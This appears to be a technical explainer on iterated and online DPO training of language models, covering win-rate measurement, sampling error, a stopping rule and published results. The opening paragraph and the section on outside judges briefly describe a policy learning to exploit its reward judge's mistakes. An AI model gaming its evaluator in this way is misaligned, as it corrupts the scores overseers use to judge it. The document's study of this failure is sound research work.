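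Refitting the reward model can also help, despite the risk of alignment collapse. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, with a second model as the judge. When the judge stayed fixed, the policy learned to exploit it. Retraining the judge on the system's own data greatly reduced this exploitation and let the policy keep improving for longer. Adding a small amount of real data near the end raised accuracy further.

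## Judging a run: measurements and published results

The training loss is a poor measure of progress across rounds, because sampled labels keep it high even for a perfect policy and resetting the reference returns it to its starting value. An engineer therefore has to judge each new policy by its responses to held-out prompts.

### Win rates against several opponents

The win rate against π_0 shows whether training has helped at all, but it becomes less sensitive as the policy improves. An improvement that multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5 raises a win rate from 50% to 60%. If the policy already wins 95% of the time, the same improvement raises the win rate only to 96.6%.

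The previous round's policy is a closer match, but comparing only successive rounds can hide a cycle. When iterated DPO falls into the three-round rotation described earlier, the policy produces only A in round 4, only C in round 5, only B in round 6 and only A again in round 7. The table gives the win rate of each row's policy against each column's.

| Policy | Against round 4 | Against round 5 | Against round 6 |
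|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 67% | | |
| Round 6 | 33% | 67% | |
| Round 7 | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The cells off the diagonal show that round 6 loses to round 4 and that round 7 is no better than round 4, although the diagonal alone looks like steady progress. A full table for π_0 and five rounds has 15 pairs of policies. Comparing each pair on 200 prompts in both presentation orders takes 6,000 queries to the judge, which is enough to detect a cycle as deep as this one.

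The judge for these comparisons should not be the training oracle, because the oracle's score also rises when the policy exploits the oracle's mistakes. If the policy's win rate under an outside judge falls while the oracle's score rises, over-optimisation is the likely cause. If both fall, the training is probably unstable. Language models can share biases, so some of the outside judgements should come from people.

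Even a small outside check can catch a serious failure. When Zhang and colleagues ran iterated DPO with 45% of the original labels flipped, after one round the policy won only 24% of comparisons with its starting point, and after three rounds it won 17%. On 100 prompts, a win rate of 24% is more than five standard errors below 50%.

### Sampling error

AlpacaEval 2.0, the test behind many of the published results, has 805 prompts. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate w on n prompts is

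√(w(1 − w)/n)

At a win rate of w = 0.5 on n = 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.76 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,600 prompts. The standard error is somewhat smaller when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

The difference between two rounds is less certain than either win rate. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, and a gain has to exceed about 4.9 points to be distinguishable from noise. The errors are usually correlated, because both policies answer the same prompts and face the same opponent. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 3.5 points. Anyone who has the individual verdicts can calculate the standard error directly by taking the difference between the two results on each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of these differences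 by √n. Published tables seldom include those verdicts, so a reader has to treat gains of two or three points between rounds as uncertain.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate biases the reported win rate upward. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.76 points. The highest of the five measurements will on average overstate the true win rate by about 2 points, and the highest of ten by about 2.7 points. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on a separate set of prompts removes this bias.

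None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, which using more prompts does not reduce. For the INPO and DENPO runs described earlier, the standard deviation across three repetitions was as high as 2.1 points, more than the sampling error of a single win rate.

### Distance from the starting policy

The KL divergence of π_t from π_0 is easy to estimate by averaging log(π_t/π_0) over responses sampled from π_t. Best-of-n sampling from π_0 is a useful baseline. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from π_0 is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. If a trained policy has ten times that divergence and an outside judge still prefers the best of 16, most of the policy's divergence has not improved quality.

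A policy can be close to π_0 and still be bad. If π_0 writes three responses equally often, a policy that always writes the worst of them is only log 3, or about 1.1, away. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that DPO can fail in this way on a fixed dataset. In their three-response example, the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data cover the best response well, but a poor response appears in only one comparison. If that comparison happens to favour the poor response, DPO loses more than 0.15 in expected reward. This happens with probability at least 10%, for any β and any number of other comparisons.

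### Variety and length

One measure of variety is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the responses it writes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it fell sharply in online training on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO, and fell less on chat prompts. They added an entropy bonus to the loss at several strengths but found it difficult to keep entropy stable throughout training. They saw no fall with offline DPO, but its responses came from the starting model, so the measurement could not have detected one.

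Comparing one attempt with several is easier to interpret when problems have checkable answers. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for one round on its own solutions. With their best filtering rule, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 64.2% to 75.8% when the model gave its single most likely answer, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 87.8% to 88.8%. Training had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If the share solved in several attempts falls while single-answer accuracy rises, the policy is losing solutions that later rounds might have needed.

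Responses can become too long or too short during training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. On mathematics, some runs collapsed to very short responses and lost accuracy. Shorter solutions were more likely to be correct at the start of training, so preferred responses tended to be short, and the unstable runs exaggerated that pattern. A gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates is a warning sign only when length affects the judge's verdicts, so the average length and the share of very short responses are worth recording separately.

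### General abilities

Training that improves a model on one task can make it worse on another. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts gave an accuracy of 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from training on mathematics alone, and a slightly higher chat score than training on chat alone.

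The order of training also affected the results. Training on mathematics after chat gave 54.7% on MATH-500, while training on chat after mathematics gave 33.3%. The second model had the higher length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, 78.8% against 71.9%, so an engineer who tested only chat quality would have preferred it.

Kim and colleagues found no such loss. After three rounds on chat prompts, their Llama-3-8B model scored slightly above its starting level on all six general tests, rising from 75.9% to 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both teams kept the reference model fixed and labelled by reward-model score, but Kim and colleagues used β = 0.05 and a large prompt set, while Lanchantin and colleagues used β = 0.01 and went through 1,000 prompts almost fifty times. The weaker penalty from the lower β and the narrow prompt set could explain the difference, though the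 reward models and test problems also differed.

### A stopping rule

Stopping at the first round without a clear gain will often end a run too early. In Zhang and colleagues' run without flipped labels, the policy beat its starting point 53% of the time after round one, 78% after round two and 84% after round three. On 805 prompts, a 53% win rate could be due to chance, so the rule would have ended the run just before its largest improvement. Each round used a different third of the prompts, which may explain the slow start.

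It helps to compare each new policy with the best one so far, because small gains then accumulate until they are measurable. With n prompts and a 95% interval, a new policy has to win by more than 0.98/√n above one half. To pass that test four times out of five, its true lead has to be about 1.4/√n, or 4.9 points at n = 805. If g is the smallest gain per round that would justify another round, a policy improving at that rate needs about

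m = 1.4/(g√n)

rounds to build up the lead, rounded up to a whole number. With g = 0.02 and 805 prompts, m is 3. With 5,000 prompts it is 1, so a larger test can save training rounds. This leads to the following rule:

1. Choose n and g, calculate m, and set limits for length, variety and general abilities. Take π_0 as the best policy so far.
2. After each round, compare the new policy with the best so far, using an outside judge, held-out prompts and both presentation orders.
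3. If the new policy wins by more than 0.98/√n above one half and stays within the limits, it becomes the best so far.
4. Stop after m rounds in a row without a new best policy. Stop at once if a policy breaks a limit or clearly loses to the best so far.
5. Keep the best policy, not the last one, and measure its final win rate on new prompts.

The full table of win rates is still necessary, because each new policy could beat the current best even if the policies form a cycle. If the table shows a cycle, raising β or reducing the on-policy share is more useful than running more rounds.

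Repeated testing also produces false successes. A policy no better than the current best passes about 2.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false success over ten rounds is about 22%. The new prompts in step 5 keep a false success from inflating the reported result, but they do not reverse the choice of that policy.

### Fresh responses against fixed data

Kim and colleagues' chat experiment is one of the clearest tests of repeated rounds. It kept the reference model fixed and used reward-model scores to rank responses for the preference labels. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

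| Policy | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| DPO on fixed data, 3 passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |

The total gain of 13.5 points is far beyond sampling error, and longer responses don't explain it, since the raw win rate rose by slightly less. The individual steps after round one are less certain. If we treat the errors as independent, round two does not clearly beat round one, but round three clearly beats round one, by 5.6 points. An engineer who required a clear gain in every round would have stopped after round two and missed that improvement.

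The 4.2-point lead over fixed data is within the noise if the errors are independent, but outside it if their correlation is 0.5. Results with other losses make the lead more convincing. On-policy preference distillation beat its fixed-data version by 7.5 points after three rounds, and REBEL beat its fixed-data version by 9.1 points after five, despite its late decline.

The summarisation experiment adds repeated runs and uses a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and β = 0.1. Kim and colleagues compared the on-policy version with a fixed-data version, which they trained for five passes over the comparisons from round one, so both versions learned from the same oracle. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version did much better in reward and in win rate as judged by GPT-5-mini. The fixed-data version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

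Using the same oracle on both sides of a comparison matters because iteration often adds a separate preference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this model explains part of iterated DPO's advantage over offline DPO. The preference model was better than the policy's implicit reward at identifying the best and worst of up to 16 responses. But the summarisation result shows that fresh responses can help even when the oracle does not change.

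### A run that levelled off

Other runs have gained less from repeated rounds. Rashidinejad and Tian's iterated DPO reached win rates of 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4% over three rounds, while their modified method, POWER-DL, reached 46.6%. POWER-DL replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term and adjusts the labels during training so that poorly supported comparisons stop updating the model.

A test of 805 prompts is too small to reliably distinguish the flattening from Kim and colleagues' steady rise, because the last steps were 0.2 and 2.3 points. POWER-DL's final lead of 4.2 points is stronger evidence, especially as the method also beat DPO in all four of the paper's single-round settings.

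The choice of pairs can also make the gain from one round nearly as large as the gain from two. In one of those settings, Rashidinejad and Tian drew five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. A single round of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.4% to 44.2%, a gain of 10.8 points. Kim and colleagues drew only two responses per prompt from the same model, and gained 7.9 points after one round and 11.2 after two. Other training settings differed, but a wider gap between the paired responses probably explains some of the larger first-round gain. A run that makes most of its gain in the first round has less room to improve in later rounds.

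Rankings of methods also vary with the setting. On a small dataset of responses from other models, IPO scored 20.1% and DPO 18.5%. On a larger dataset, with a different starting model, IPO scored 10.6% and DPO 22.5%.

### Repeated rounds on mathematics

Pang, Yuan and colleagues had an early success on reasoning in 2024 with *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. In each round, they sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat for each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, adding the human solution to the correct group, and used the previous round's policy as the reference with β = 0.1. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds.

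The test has 1,319 problems, so a difference between rounds needs to be about three points to stand out from the noise. The first two gains are well above that, the third is barely above it, and the last, of 0.5 points, is within the noise. Every round used the same training problems, and as the model improved it made fewer mistakes to learn from. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to try to get enough incorrect solutions.

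They also tested whether the second round helped only by supplying more data. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two ordinary rounds. Because the reference model changed, the second round also halved the overall strength of the KL penalty. But they had tried β = 0.05 before settling on 0.1, so a weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

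The loss included an extra term that raised the probability of correct solutions. Without it, one round reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and the probability of the preferred solutions fell during training. Lanchantin and colleagues added the same kind of term to online DPO and saw no benefit. In their runs the preferred responses did not lose much probability, so the term had little to correct.

Tu and colleagues ran six rounds on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 problems. They too paired correct with incorrect solutions, but their published loss keeps π_0 as the reference. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Progress nearly stopped after three rounds, and they attribute some further gains to higher sampling temperatures in the last three rounds.

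The gain depended heavily on the starting model. One round on self-generated solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four tests from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 26.5%. This fits the theory that the loop needs a starting policy that already produces good responses fairly often.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Tu and colleagues compared their final model with others trained from the same starting point. Two models trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems averaged 48.8% and 47.7%, and another iterated DPO model, trained on 200,000 problems, averaged 47.0%. These scores are too close to rank because each average has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and one more correct answer on the 30-problem test raises the average by 0.7 points. Tu and colleagues also took some scores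 from other teams' reports instead of running the tests themselves.

The difference in compute is much larger. Iterated DPO took less than a day on four A800 processors. One of the two reinforcement learning runs took a day and a half on 32 H100s, and the other took a day on eight A100s. Tu and colleagues still expect reinforcement learning to have an advantage in long, large-scale training, because DPO explores less, but they did not test this in their six rounds.

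Lanchantin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training one model with the same rewards under each method. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. In the semi-online run, the weights used to generate responses were updated every ten steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and two chat scores, each from two judges. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

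| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beats offline DPO in every column, and on the chat tests the margin is far larger than the sampling error. Whether online DPO or GRPO scores higher depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads by 5.1 points with GPT-4-1106 as judge, but GRPO leads by 3.9 with GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval win rate of the same online DPO model differs by 20 points between judges. The semi-online model scores about as well as the online one in most columns, but 7.4 points lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge.

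On chat, all the DPO runs kept the reference fixed, so the comparison isolates the effect of fresh responses. On mathematics, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference whenever they updated the model that generated the responses, while the offline run did not, so some of the online advantage there may come from the updated reference. Without those updates, online DPO was more prone to the collapse in response length. The training signal fades here because an answer checker stops producing pairs for a problem once all the sampled answers are correct, so this result can differ from the theory of a moving reference, which might suggest the opposite.

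Two further experiments suggest that the form of the loss matters less than the data. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a DPO loss that used every pairing of correct and incorrect responses, and another that combined DPO with GRPO, but neither made a substantial difference. *Humanline* (2025) cites a similar finding that PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, performs about as well as offline DPO when it also learns from static data. The same paper notes that online training reaches higher peak performance but requires more computation and is less stable.

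### How the designs differ

The table sets out the choices behind the main repeated-training runs.

| Run | Label rule | Sampler | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, chat and summaries | Higher reward-model score wins | Two responses from the current policy | Fixed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Highest score against lowest | Latest synchronised policy | Fixed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Correct against incorrect | Latest synchronised policy | Updated at each synchronisation |
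| Pang and colleagues | Correct against incorrect | 30 responses from the previous round's policy, plus human solutions | Previous round's policy |
| Tu and colleagues | Correct against incorrect | Current policy, at rising temperatures | Fixed |

These runs always mark the better-scoring response as the winner, so β limits the policy much less than the formulas for sampled labels imply. Policies trained with similar values of β in two papers may therefore end up at different distances from π_0. The distance depends as much on the learning rate and the number of steps, so it is worth measuring directly.

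### Use in released models

Several developers now use online DPO late in training, often after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes online DPO as the last training stage for the reasoning models, meant to improve conversation and instruction following. The instruct models, which don't reason before answering, go through the same procedure. For the reasoning models, Mistral removes the reasoning from each response before the reward model scores it, so the oracle compares only the final answers, and two responses with the same answer tie even if their reasoning differs.

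*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes Swiss open models of two sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model went straight from reinforcement learning to online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model first had a stage of offline DPO on a static dataset, which improved all its results. The developers took the prompts for the online stage from an existing preference dataset and discarded its responses and labels, so each model learned from comparisons of its own responses. One pass covered about 243,000 prompts, with β = 0.1 for both models. This is over 200 times as many prompts as Lanchantin and colleagues used for chat, which should reduce the risk of a narrow prompt set damaging other abilities.

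*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop closer to the one in the theory. The model writes new responses during training, and the reward model's win probability serves as a soft label, so a 55% preference pushes the model only weakly towards the preferred response. The developers stopped training early when their evaluation scores levelled off, and they report that alignment improved and reasoning ability was preserved. A released model's scores reflect its whole training pipeline, so measuring what online DPO contributed requires testing the checkpoints immediately before and after that stage.
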